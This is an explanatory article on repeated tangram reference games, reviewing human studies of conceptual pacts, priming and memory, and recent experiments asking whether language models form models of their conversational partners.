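# Repeated human-AI interaction as a test of whether a model understands its partner

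## What is measured when two partners repeat a task?

Two people who repeat a task together many times usually get faster, make fewer mistakes and need fewer words. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s, mostly with a game in which one player describes pictures and the other has to find them. They often interpret the improvement as a sign that each player has formed an idea of what the other knows. Researchers now run the same game with AI systems, mostly large language models. If improvement shows that people have formed an idea of what their partner knows, then whether an AI system improves may show whether it has done so too.

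When a player's descriptions get shorter over repeated rounds, that alone doesn't show that the player is using knowledge of its partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, had to describe a figure made of a few triangles and squares. In the first round it called the figure a leaping dancer with a raised arm and a skinny leg, and by the fifth round just "leaping dancer". The change could mean that GPT-5 remembered the partner finding the dancer before and trusted that two words would now be enough. But the researchers had also instructed it to keep its descriptions very short and to make them shorter as the game went on, which would shorten them for any partner.

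### How the game works

In a repeated reference game, one partner, the director, knows which picture is the target and describes it. The other, the matcher, has to pick it out. They repeat this over a series of rounds with the same pictures.

In the classic version, from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), eight pairs of Stanford students sat at two tables with an opaque screen between them. Both students in a pair had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a figure made from the seven simple shapes of an old Chinese puzzle. A tangram may look a bit like a person or a rabbit, or like nothing recognizable. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six, while the other, the matcher, had them in random order. The director went through the positions one by one while the matcher rearranged her cards to fit, and both could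 talk as much as they liked. When the pair thought they had finished, the experimenters told them which positions did not match, then shuffled both sets of cards for the next round. The six rounds took about 25 minutes.

Tangrams suit this task because nobody has a ready name for them. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tried it with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" from the start, which left no room for improvement. With tangrams, one director first described a figure as a person who's ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The students misplaced only 2% of the figures, so the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in effort.

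The matcher sometimes supplied the shorter name. In one exchange, the director described a person carrying something like an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left, and the director used her name for it in the next round. The savings in words are therefore a joint result, and a count of the director's words alone doesn't show who adapted.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took the game from Robert Krauss and his colleagues, and they credit Krauss and Weinheimer (1964) with first finding that people shorten their descriptions when they refer to the same figure repeatedly. Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers did so only if the listener could talk back, which is a first hint that repetition alone does not fully explain the shortening.

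Later experiments use different rules, which affect what a gain can mean. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images. They used pictures of 12 baskets, kept one player as director for all four rounds and let both players type freely. The matcher also saw four extra baskets, so that the last choice would not be trivial. Jones and colleagues had players go through ten tangrams five times, swapping roles after every picture. The director sent one message, the matcher picked a figure without replying, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Under those rules, a matcher cannot ask a question and can offer a better name only when it is her turn to direct.

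### The four measures

Most of these studies report some version of the same four numbers, which are easiest to grasp from a small invented case.

A matcher has four figures in front of her, and the director has to describe two of them so that she can pick them out. In round 1 the director describes the first as "a leaping dancer with a raised arm and a skinny leg" (11 words). The matcher asks whether the dancer faces right, the director says yes, and the matcher says "got it". After these four turns, she picks the correct figure. The director describes the second as "a kneeling man holding a big square box" (8 words), and the matcher says "okay". After two turns, she picks the wrong figure. Both players then learn which choices were right. In round 2 the director calls the first figure "the leaping dancer" (3 words), rethinks the second, and calls it "the kneeling waiter with a tray" (6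 words). The matcher says "okay" each time and gets both right.

*Accuracy* is the share of targets that the matcher gets right. *Words per description* is the average length of the director's descriptions. *Turns per target* is the average number of times either player speaks before the pair moves on. *Lexical overlap* is the share of words in a description that the pair already used for the same thing, and Zeng and colleagues compute it for each target like this:

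overlap in round *i* = (content words that the descriptions in rounds *i* − 1 and *i* share) ÷ (content words in the description in round *i*)

Content words carry the meaning, so "the", "a" and "with" are not counted. Both content words in "the leaping dancer" occurred in round 1, which gives 2/2. "The kneeling waiter with a tray" has three content words, and only "kneeling" occurred in round 1, which gives 1/3.

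| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Words per description | (11 + 8)/2 = 9.5 | (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 |
| Turns per target | (4 + 2)/2 = 3 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 |
| Lexical overlap | no earlier round | (2/2 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.67 |

This pair improved on every measure, but overlap is hard to interpret on its own. Jones and colleagues use a different formula, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different words that two descriptions share by the number of different words that occur in either. If we count every word, the step from the long dancer description to the short one scores 2/10, or 0.2, on this index, but 1 on the first formula. The score is lower only because the description got shorter, so overlap figures from the two papers are not comparable. A director who repeats all 11 words exactly scores 1 on both formulas without saving anyone any effort,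 which is why Zeng and colleagues interpret overlap only together with length.

Word counts can fall within a round for reasons unrelated to the partner. In the first round of the 1986 experiment, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each step from the first position to the twelfth, partly because a director can say less to single out a card when fewer remain. By the sixth round, the decline was only 0.4 words per step, although the cards ran out at the same rate. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that by then the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted, which depend little on which other cards remain.

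Every word takes a person effort, so a person who can safely say less usually will. Jones and colleagues point out that a language model has no such built-in reason to be brief. A model could in principle correctly predict that its partner would understand two words and still produce fifty. A word count that stays flat as the task is repeated is therefore weaker evidence that a model fails to understand its partner than it would be for a person.

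### What partners might know about each other

Theory of mind is the broad name for working out what others know, believe, want or can do, and using that to predict or respond to them. Its classic test is the false-belief task. In the version Wellman (2024) describes in *Theory of Mind*, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer, and the toy ends up in a cupboard while Jill is away. The child is then asked where Jill will look for it. Younger children say the cupboard because that is where the toy is, while older children say the drawer because they can separate what Jill thinks from what they know. Children all over the world make this change, typically in the preschool years.

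The task with Jill concerns one belief at one moment. A director in a reference game needs a partner model, which is narrower and lasts longer. It consists of information about this particular matcher that the director infers from earlier rounds and uses to choose what to say to her. Someone could answer every question about Jill correctly and still fail to keep track of which description confused the matcher ten minutes ago.

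Much of what a partner model would have to contain is common ground, which is what both partners know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. The two men now have the same information, but neither knows that the other has it. If Betty writes to both in one email, her visit becomes common ground between them.

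Taken literally, "know that they share" never ends, because Fred must know that Barney knows that Fred knows, and so on. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people after four steps, and it is implausible that anyone works through them all before saying "the ice skater". In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative, in which two people need only a shared basis, an event that is evident to both and that shows each of them that it is evident to both. In the reference game, the previous round supplies this basis, since both players were there when "leaping dancer" led to the right card. If Lewis is right, a record of what happened between the partners may replace much of the seemingly endless reasoning about minds, and computers handle records well.

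Psychologists call it a conceptual pact when two partners settle on a phrase such as "the leaping dancer", temporarily agreeing with each other on how to refer to something. A convention is a way of referring that a whole community shares, as English speakers share "dog" and French speakers "chien". (Some papers, including Jones and colleagues', use "convention" for pacts as well.) The difference matters for language models because, as Zeng and colleagues argue, their training text mostly reflects conventions, whereas a pact has to come out of the conversation. A model that writes "the ice skater" may be keeping a pact with its partner, or it may have produced a phrase that most English speakers would find apt.

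### What a language model can carry from one round to the next

A person who has played five rounds of a game keeps memories of them in the brain. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it talks to a user, so earlier rounds normally affect its behaviour only through the text it receives. In-context learning is a model's change of behaviour in response to earlier text, without any change in its weights. A model that is given four rounds of a game may play the fifth differently, but if those rounds are removed from its input, they no longer affect its play.

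A model with fixed weights can adapt only through the prompt, the conversation so far or some external memory, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains for AI agents in general. Zeng and colleagues included the full history of both players' messages in the input to their model, GPT-5.2, so it could use the earlier rounds. Stored notes can preserve information over longer gaps. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) had a system turn each finished episode into short rules in plain language and supply the relevant ones later. The success rates of two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, rose as these notes accumulated but stayed flat without the memory. Work on continual learning, such as Google Research's *The sleep framework*, may eventually make fixed weights less common. For now, because the weights are fixed, experimenters can delete the history or swap it for another partner's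 and run the same round again, which they can't do with people.

An AI system can have the history in its input without using it to fit its partner. Researchers usually try to show that it does use the history with the four measures. If the pair became more accurate and briefer over the rounds, they conclude that the players, including the AI system, formed models of each other. But the same changes could come from practice at the task, from a learned style (habits of wording from training that would appear with any partner), from copying earlier text, or from the other partner doing all the adapting.

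## Do people become more efficient because they model each other?

Psychologists disagree about why people improve in repeated reference games, and AI researchers now have to choose between much the same explanations. Some psychologists think partners become faster and briefer because each keeps track of what the two have agreed on. Others think most of the improvement comes from simpler processes, such as reusing words one has just heard, which would help with almost any partner. If people can improve without thinking much about each other, a machine's improvement can't prove that it models its partner.

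### The case for partner-specific agreements

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, who ran the classic tangram experiment, argued that partners try to keep their combined effort low, not just the speaker's. A director may offer a rough description and let the matcher object, because a short exchange can take them less effort than a perfect first attempt. In *Let's you do that*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues contrast this theory with a stricter one, in which each partner has to take in what the other knows before speaking. If the partners share the work, each only has to report what she alone knows, and the director can wait for the matcher to say that she is lost.

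Brennan and Clark (1996) then proposed that partners form conceptual pacts. In their experiment, speakers first described a shoe among objects of other kinds, so "the shoe" was enough. When the other objects were shoes too, the speakers switched to names like "the pennyloafer". Then the original objects came back, and many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer". Economy alone can't explain this, since the name was now more specific than necessary. Either a pact or habit could explain it, and telling them apart requires changing the partner.

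Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) ran an experiment that Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) take as their starting point in *From partners to populations*. After pairs had played six rounds in the usual way, a newcomer who had seen none of them replaced the listener. Speakers went back to the longer descriptions they had used at the beginning, then shortened them again over the next six rounds. If a speaker had simply got used to saying "the ice skater", they would have said it to the newcomer too. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time throughout, so the speakers seem to have adjusted in advance rather than in response to mistakes.

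Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, looked for the same thing in listeners. In their study, 24 listeners followed instructions about unusual objects from two speakers, who took turns in the room so that neither seemed to know what the other had said. One speaker established a name for an object. Later, either that speaker or the other one called the object by the old name or a new one, while the researchers tracked the listener's eyes. A new name slowed listeners more when it came from the speaker who had established the old one. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, put the difference at about 286 milliseconds. When the old name was kept, it made no measurable difference which speaker used it.

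Listeners apparently expected each speaker to keep using her own terms but did not expect a stranger to use them. Matthews and colleagues (2010) ran a similar experiment with children between three and five. The children were most confused when the same adult changed a name, but they were less forgiving than adult listeners and often protested aloud when a new adult used a different name too.

### Priming, precedents and ordinary memory

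Pickering and Garrod (2004) proposed that partners come to talk alike mainly through priming, the automatic tendency to reuse recently encountered words or structures, regardless of who used them. On their account, sharing words also aligns the partners' understanding of the situation, without either having to work out what the other knows. Some alignment does seem to happen this way. Ostrand and Ferreira (2019) had people talk with two experimenters who each preferred a different sentence structure, such as "give the girl the book" or "give the book to the girl". Participants picked up the structures they heard, but did not use each one more with the experimenter who favoured it.

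Priming is a weaker explanation for why descriptions get shorter. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it should lead a speaker to repeat a long description in full, since all of its words are equally recent. Speakers also shorten their descriptions when the listener can't speak and the only feedback is whether the listener chose correctly, so they have no wording from the listener to copy. Shortening therefore doesn't require a listener who talks back, although Krauss and Weinheimer's early result might suggest that it does. If the feedback shows that the listener keeps choosing wrongly, the descriptions stay long. In Hupet and Chantraine (1992), people repeatedly described the same targets for an imagined partner who would supposedly read the descriptions later. Their descriptions didn't get shorter, and some got longer. These speakers had as much repetition as in a real game but never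 found out whether anyone had understood them.

Barr and Keysar (2002) made a different case for simplicity. They accepted that an established name, or "precedent", helps listeners a great deal, but doubted that it matters who established it. In one experiment, 36 listeners rearranged objects together with a live speaker and also heard a recorded speaker through headphones. The listeners found an object about 1,500 milliseconds faster if it already had a name. This advantage was only 50 milliseconds larger if the live speaker herself had introduced the name, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

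In another of their experiments, a woman's voice first called a picture of a car "the sportscar" and a picture of a flower "the carnation", to distinguish them from other cars and flowers. Later, the two pictures appeared together and a voice said "car". Listeners had learned to expect the specific names, so they tended to glance at the carnation, whose name starts with the same sound. They did this about as much when the speaker was a man who had just arrived and couldn't have known the names.

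A third explanation is that people adjust to a partner through ordinary memory, without reasoning about the partner's mind. In *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, Horton and Gerrig (2005) suggest that people just store ordinary memories of what happened, and that the sight or voice of a person brings back whatever they connect with that person. When someone talks to Claire, they first think of things that involve Claire, which she usually knows about. Clark and Marshall had earlier proposed that people keep a kind of diary of events that notes who was present. Horton and Gerrig doubt that anyone could maintain one. If Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job, each friend would have to check that the other three had heard and understood her, and record the result.

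This shortcut should sometimes cause mistakes, and Horton and Gerrig looked for them in 400 minutes of recorded phone calls between friends and relatives. One caller began, "I told you about the shampoo did I tell you?", but the other person hadn't heard about it. Another mentioned a child called Colby and then wondered whether the friend already knew about him. Horton and Gerrig think that because the friend belonged to the group the caller would normally have told, the caller had trouble separating a memory of telling the group from a memory of telling her.

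They also tested the idea in a reference game. In *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, each director worked with two matchers in turn. Directors showed more audience design, meaning they fitted what they said to what the particular listener knew, when it was easy to remember which pictures went with which matcher. The researchers think speakers adapt to a listener as far as the relevant memories come to mind in the time that normal conversation allows.

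An experiment on proper names by Barr and colleagues (2014) comes close to separating memory from reasoning about what the speaker knows. People identified a person called Kevin, for example, more quickly when a friend who shared their knowledge of Kevin said the name than when a stranger did. The advantage was no smaller when the friend was quoting someone who didn't share that knowledge. If listeners had been reasoning about what the quoted person knew, the friend's voice should not have helped in that case.

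### Ten eye-tracking experiments combined

Because the listener experiments seemed to contradict one another, Kronmüller and Barr obtained the data from ten of them, including those by Barr and Keysar and by Metzing and Brennan. They calculated how much more likely listeners were to be looking at the named object than at the others at each moment after the speaker began to name it. Listeners did better with an old name than with a new one, whoever was speaking. This advantage became reliable at about 400 milliseconds and kept growing. Listeners got an additional boost when the old name came from the person who had introduced it, but this boost peaked at 450 milliseconds and was no longer reliable by 700. The two early experiments had timed only particular looks at the target, so they could easily have missed such a brief effect. The extra confusion when a speaker abandons her own name for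 an object became reliable only at about 800 milliseconds.

Kronmüller and Barr then asked how much of the overall benefit depends on the partner. If *S* is the advantage of an old name over a new one with the same speaker, and *D* is that advantage with a different speaker, their index is

partner-specificity = 2*S* ÷ (*S* + *D*) − 1

The index is 0 if an old name helps equally with both speakers and 1 if it helps only with the original speaker. An advantage of 30 points with the original speaker and 10 with a different one would give 60/40 − 1 = 0.5. Over the course of a trial, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, with a mean of 0.55. At that mean, the benefit with a speaker who had never agreed to the name was a little under half of the average benefit across the two speakers.

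The other half doesn't all have to come from thinking about the speaker's knowledge. In one of the ten experiments, some listeners had to remember a string of digits while they searched. This didn't weaken the early boost from a familiar voice, as expected if the voice simply triggers a memory. But it delayed listeners' tolerance for a new speaker's new name from about 900 milliseconds to more than 2,400. Kronmüller and Barr think that a new name for an old object confuses listeners at first, whoever says it, and that they recover by remembering that this speaker wasn't there when the old name came up. That recovery takes effort and does look like reasoning about another person.

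Not everyone accepts this reading. Brown-Schmidt (2009) found the boost from a familiar speaker in live conversations, but it disappeared when she played recordings of the same speech to new listeners. This suggests that people track agreements better when they have helped make them. Other experiments with recorded speech did find partner effects, but *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (Barr and colleagues, 2025) still describes the influence of common ground on moment-to-moment understanding as controversial. This evidence is also limited in what it can settle about repeated reference games, because the ten experiments measured where listeners look in the first second and a half, whereas the best-known gain in those games is that directors use fewer words.

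### Learning about one partner and about people in general

Hawkins and colleagues have a theory of the directors' side. In their model, a speaker holds beliefs at two levels: what words mean to each particular partner, and what they tend to mean to people in general. If φ stands for one partner's meanings, Θ for those of the community, and *D* for everything that has happened with this partner, the speaker updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

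P(φ, Θ | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first factor on the right is how well a set of meanings explains what the partner did. The second is how typical those meanings would be in the community, and the third is what the speaker believed about the community beforehand. The model is hierarchical because a success with one partner also changes Θ a little, and the speaker's expectations for the next partner come from Θ.

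The speaker then weighs the chance of being understood against the cost of more words. With the weights that Hawkins and colleagues used in their main simulations of shortening, the value of a description is

0.76 × ln(chance of being understood) − 0.24 × cost

A simplified example shows why descriptions get shorter with one partner and longer again with a new one. Suppose a speaker can say "the dancer", which takes 1 unit of effort, or add a second phrase about the raised arm, which brings the effort to 2. The longer description works 90% of the time, so its value is 0.76 × ln 0.9 − 0.24 × 2, or about −0.56. "The dancer" alone is better only if it works more than about 66% of the time.

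The speaker doesn't know that chance, so she represents her uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) is like having seen *a* successes and *b* failures, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). She starts with Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 0.5, so she chooses the longer description. For simplicity, every success of the longer description also counts as a success for the label inside it. After two successes with partner A, the mean is 4/6, or 0.67, and she can drop the second phrase. After four successes, the distribution is Beta(6, 2), with a mean of 0.75.

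Now partner B replaces A, and after four successes with B, partner C replaces B. The speaker's first words to B and to C depend on how similar she thinks people are.

| The speaker treats partners as | First description for B | First description for C |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ("no pooling") | 2/4 = 0.5, long | 2/4 = 0.5, long |
| Identical ("complete pooling") | 6/8 = 0.75, short | 10/12 ≈ 0.83, short |
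| Partly alike ("partial pooling") | 3/5 = 0.6, long | 4/6 ≈ 0.67, short |

In the last row, each success with an earlier partner counts as a quarter of a success with a new one. The quarter is invented for the example, but in the actual model the discount follows from how much the speaker believes people differ.

Hawkins and colleagues tested the three possibilities with 92 people in groups of four. Everyone played four rounds with each of the other three members, always with the same four tangrams. Players typed to each other, swapped roles every round and saw whether each choice was right. They could tell they had a new partner from a waiting screen and a differently coloured figure.

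Of the three models, only partial pooling predicts all the results. Descriptions got shorter over time with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the previous partner. Log word count rose by 0.43 when the partner changed and fell by 0.20 from one partner's first description to the next partner's. If these are natural logarithms, speakers used about 50% more words when the partner changed, but each partner's first description was about 18% shorter than the previous partner's.

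Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the word counts can't rule out another explanation. People might treat every partner as unrelated and simply get better at describing tangrams, which would also shorten their first descriptions for each new partner. But members of a group increasingly used the same words as each other, even when they weren't currently partners, while different groups settled on different words. Practice alone should not produce a vocabulary specific to each group. This evidence is indirect, though, and the researchers suggest adding filler pictures to future games to check.

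### Practice, and what carries over to new pictures

*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) controlled for practice more directly. In the experiment, 151 pairs played five rounds with a set of ten tangrams. Five tangrams were the target in every round, and the other five were each the target only once. Accuracy, number of words and speed all improved much more for the repeated tangrams, and accuracy did not improve for one-time tangrams that came up later. Getting used to the task does not explain this difference, because it should have made players equally quick with a tangram that was the target for the first time in round 5.

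This rules out general practice as the main cause, and also fatigue, which might make anyone type less. It doesn't show that the gains are specific to the partner, because players described both kinds of tangram to the same person. Someone who has worked out that a shape looks like a happy dog might be quicker to say so to anybody. But in the other experiments, where partners changed, speakers went back to long descriptions for a newcomer, which they would have had no reason to do if remembering the shape were enough.

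Ji and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agreement about one picture spreads to others. Before the game, each player described 20 other tangrams alone, and after it they described the same 20 again for their partner, who could not reply. The pairs had never discussed these tangrams, but each tangram resembled one from the game. The researchers used a language model to convert the descriptions into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the partners' lists were. Similarity, which has a maximum of 1, rose by about 0.03.

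That change is small, and its cause is uncertain. Players wrote the first set for nobody in particular and the second for a partner, after about half an hour of learning what helps someone pick out a tangram. This could have made their wording more alike even without an agreement. A larger rise for tangrams that resembled the repeated ones would be better evidence. Ji and colleagues estimated a 94% probability of a difference in that direction, but the difference was only about 0.01.

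They found a clearer pattern when they compared what the same player wrote during and after the game. The more a new shape looked like one the player had discussed, the more similar the two descriptions were, and this similarity rose fastest among the shapes that looked most alike. Players seem to have learned a way of seeing certain shapes, not just a name for one card. This makes a gain on new pictures hard to interpret, because a player could use that way of seeing with a different partner.

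### How much mind-reading does this take?

These experiments suggest that people need some memory of what worked with whom and a reasonable guess about everyone else, but not that they need to work out what a partner thinks they believe. Shintel and Keysar (2007) tested this by varying only whether knowledge of a name was mutual. Some listeners watched a video of a speaker naming objects together with that speaker, so both knew that the listener had heard the names. Others watched it alone and had no reason to think the speaker knew this. When the speaker later switched to different names, both groups took longer to find the objects, by about the same amount, even though only the first group had common ground with the speaker by a strict definition.

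Brown and Dell (1987) suggested a way to make the guess about everyone else with very little effort. A speaker can plan for a generic listener, who is just like her except that he doesn't yet know what she is about to say. Kronmüller and Barr think that listeners may likewise assume a generic speaker, which would explain why so much of the benefit of an established name doesn't depend on who is talking.

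People also fail at partner modelling in ways that would count against a machine. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* describes research by Horton and Spieler in which older speakers gave long, idiosyncratic descriptions to familiar and unfamiliar partners alike. *How speakers adapt object descriptions to listeners under load* (Vogels, Howcroft and colleagues, 2019) suggests that speakers may consider a listener's needs only when the signs are strong enough, and may not revise their view of those needs as the task goes on. Nobody concludes from such results that these speakers lack a theory of mind. They had the ability and didn't use it, or they didn't recall what they needed in time.

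It would therefore be unfair to require an AI system to fit every description to its partner before crediting it with a partner model, since much of what people say in these games would fail that test. A system that keeps track of which names a partner has understood, and falls back on general expectations for a stranger, is doing what Hawkins and colleagues think people do. It is more useful to compare the system with real human pairs under the same rules. The standard shouldn't be too lenient, though, because people can succeed by planning for someone like themselves only when their listeners are like them, as they usually are, and a language model that plays with a person can't count on that.

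## What would count as modelling a partner?

Several quite different systems would use fewer words as the same game went on, and not all of them would be modelling their partner.

### Five ways to direct the same game

Suppose an AI director plays five rounds of the tangram game with a matcher called Mia. One figure looks a bit like an ice skater, and Mia finds it in round 1 after a long description that includes the words "ice skater". She picks the wrong card whenever a description mentions a parallelogram, one of the seven tangram pieces.

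The simplest director follows a fixed policy that works well with anyone. It gives a full description every time, such as "a person on one leg with both arms stretched out in front", from which most people would find the card. Mia may get faster with practice, but the director's descriptions never get shorter.

Another director has learned in training to use fewer words at each repetition, so it describes the skater in twelve words in round 1 and two in round 5. It would shorten the description just as much if Mia kept choosing the wrong card.

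A copying director reuses phrases that came before a correct choice in the text of the earlier rounds. It responds to Mia's mistakes, since it doesn't repeat phrases that failed, but it ignores who understood the phrases that worked. If a newcomer, Tom, replaces Mia and the old rounds stay in the input, the director also uses "the ice skater" with Tom.

A director that tracks its partners links each past exchange to the partner involved. It gives Tom a long description and goes back to the short one when Mia returns. It also stops mentioning parallelograms to her, even when describing new figures.

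A belief-tracking director can also handle cases where Mia is wrong. Suppose the director called the kneeling figure "the waiter" by mistake in round 3, and only the director saw the correction. Mia still thinks "the waiter" means the kneeling figure, so the director predicts that she will pick that card if it uses the name again. The director also tracks what Mia believes about it. If she has decided that it mixes up left and right, she will reverse its directions. Once it fixes the error, it has to tell her, or she will keep reversing directions that are now correct.

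| Director | The skater, for Mia in round 5 | The skater, for Tom | A new figure, for Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Long | Long | Long, may mention a parallelogram |
| Learned style | Two words | Two words | Depends on the schedule |
| Copying | "The ice skater" | "The ice skater" | Has nothing to copy |
| Partner-tracking | "The ice skater" | Long | Avoids "parallelogram" |
| Belief-tracking | "The ice skater" | Long | Avoids "parallelogram" and any name Mia has misunderstood |

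In round 5 with Mia, four of the five directors produce nearly the same short description. But only the partner-tracking and belief-tracking directors have a partner model, because only they have information about Mia that they wouldn't apply to Tom. Whether a system has a partner model in this sense depends on what information it has and how it uses that information. Having one doesn't settle whether the system is conscious.

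Copying what worked earlier can look like modelling a partner. If Mia is the only person in a language model's input, everything that worked earlier worked with her, so copying it will suit her quite well. In Horton and Gerrig's account, the sight or voice of a friend reminds people of certain things, which is only a little more elaborate than copying. The difference between copying and modelling a partner shows when the partner changes or an unfamiliar figure comes up.

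### Is it enough to adapt well?

A partner-tracking director might have an explicit description of Mia, such as "doesn't know geometry terms", or it might behave as if it had one. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes no difference. They treat theory of mind as an ability and think an ability should be defined by the problem it solves rather than the method it uses.

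Riemer and colleagues give two reasons for not making an explicit model part of the definition. First, a system can predict someone perfectly without describing her mental state, if it relies on something that always accompanies that state. A director that has learned only that Mia fails after the word "parallelogram" predicts her next failure as well as one that has also learned why. The second reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Model-based systems predict what will happen and then choose an action, while model-free systems learn only which actions have led to rewards in which situations. Both kinds can represent the same behaviours.

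The second reason is weaker when a game lasts only five or six rounds, because two kinds of system that end up behaving the same way may not get there equally fast. A director that only records which words failed would have to try "trapezium" and "right angle" on Mia too before giving them up. One that has concluded she doesn't know geometry terms could drop them all after one or two failures. So although an explicit model may not be necessary, how quickly and how widely a system adapts is still evidence about what it has learned.

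Some researchers reject the goal of adapting to particular partners. They want AI agents to play a game-theoretic equilibrium, which protects a player against the worst possible opponent, whoever it is actually playing. This is a version of the fixed policy. Riemer and colleagues accept that it is the best choice in a closed system where every player is an AI, but they reply that language models mostly deal with people, who don't play optimally, and that an agent does better with people if it adapts to the particular person.

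Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, want to know more than how well a system does. They start from the fact that people watch what someone does and draw conclusions about her mental state. Call the actions *A*, the conclusion *M* and the mental process that leads from one to the other *f*. A language model that reads about the same actions reaches its own conclusion *M*′ through its own process *f*′. Two questions are then possible:

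- behaviour-matching: is *M*′ the same as *M*?
- computation-matching: is *f*′ the same as *f*?

Saying that a model "has" theory of mind can mean that its answers match people's, that it also reaches them in the same way, or that this shared way involves using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer beliefs from actions. Each claim includes the one before it. Hu and colleagues think this ambiguity explains much of the disagreement about language models. Favourable studies have mostly shown that the answers match, while sceptical ones have mostly tried to show that the process differs, so both can be right.

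They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies. Whenever someone finds a product missing from the table, the program's owner can add it, which raises the program's score but doesn't make it able to multiply. In another example, an engineer builds a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognizes itself.

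In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up a suitable next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the people who wrote them. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

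In practice, nobody could build such a table even for tangrams. In a game with 12 figures and six rounds, the director gives 72 descriptions. If the matcher responds to each only by choosing one of 12 cards, there are 12⁷², or about 5 × 10⁷⁷, possible histories, and the table would need a next description for each. A director that does well with many unfamiliar partners must therefore be working out what to say. But someone could build a table of answers to a few dozen well-known test questions.

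Hu and colleagues favour computation-matching, partly because nobody can test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They recommend tests that change the surface details but keep the same principle. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes show a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

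For repeated reference games, however, researchers don't agree on what the human process is. Hawkins and colleagues think people update beliefs at two levels, while Horton and Gerrig think people rely mostly on ordinary memory. Requiring a system to match the human process would also be odd, because a director that kept a perfect record of every round with every partner would work differently from a person but could model its partners better. A reasonable standard is stricter than Riemer and colleagues' and looser than Hu and colleagues'. The system needn't work as people do, but its success has to depend on information about the particular partner.

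### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Psychologists who study animals have argued over a similar problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In one experiment, Hare, Call and Tomasello hid food while a low-ranking chimpanzee watched. The chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if a dominant rival had not seen where it was hidden. It was also more willing to approach if one rival had seen the food but a different rival then took its place.

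Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that the chimpanzee could have predicted what Joe and Mary would do without understanding that Joe knew where the food was and Mary didn't. It could have used a simpler rule, that someone who was there and facing the food will probably go for it and someone who wasn't there probably won't. To conclude that Joe knows, the chimpanzee would first have to notice that he was present and looking. But noticing that is already enough to predict what he will do, so the idea of knowing adds nothing. They argue that better controls can't solve the problem, because every new control gives the animal another piece of behaviour to go by. Derek Penn and Povinelli made the same case in 2007 against later experiments, including some with birds.

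The objection applies even if chimpanzees can think abstractly. Povinelli and Vonk think they probably form abstract categories of behaviour, such as a threat display, and use them to predict what comes next. A director could predict Mia's choices in the same way. Thinking "she picked the right card after 'ice skater', so she will again" would lead to the same description in round 5 as thinking "she knows what I mean by 'ice skater'".

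One reply is that an idea about a mental state can reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose there are four signs that Mia is lost (a wrong choice, a long pause, a question and a false start) and three responses that could help her. A director that links each sign directly to each response needs 4 × 3 = 12 rules. If all the signs feed into one variable, "Mia is lost", and the responses depend on that variable, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7. Andrew Whiten proposed looking for variables of this kind in animals. Povinelli and Vonk agree that animals have internal variables and that some results could in principle favour a variable that stands for a mental state. But they don't think the chimpanzee results do, because a variable that stands for a category of behaviour would explain them equally well.

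They suggest a different kind of test, adapted from an idea of Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue bucket, and finds that when she puts them over her head, she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people she can beg for food, one with the red bucket over his head and one with the blue. She has never seen anyone else wear the buckets, so if she begs from the person in the blue one, she can't have learned to do this by watching how people in buckets behave. She must have used her own experience to work out what someone else can see.

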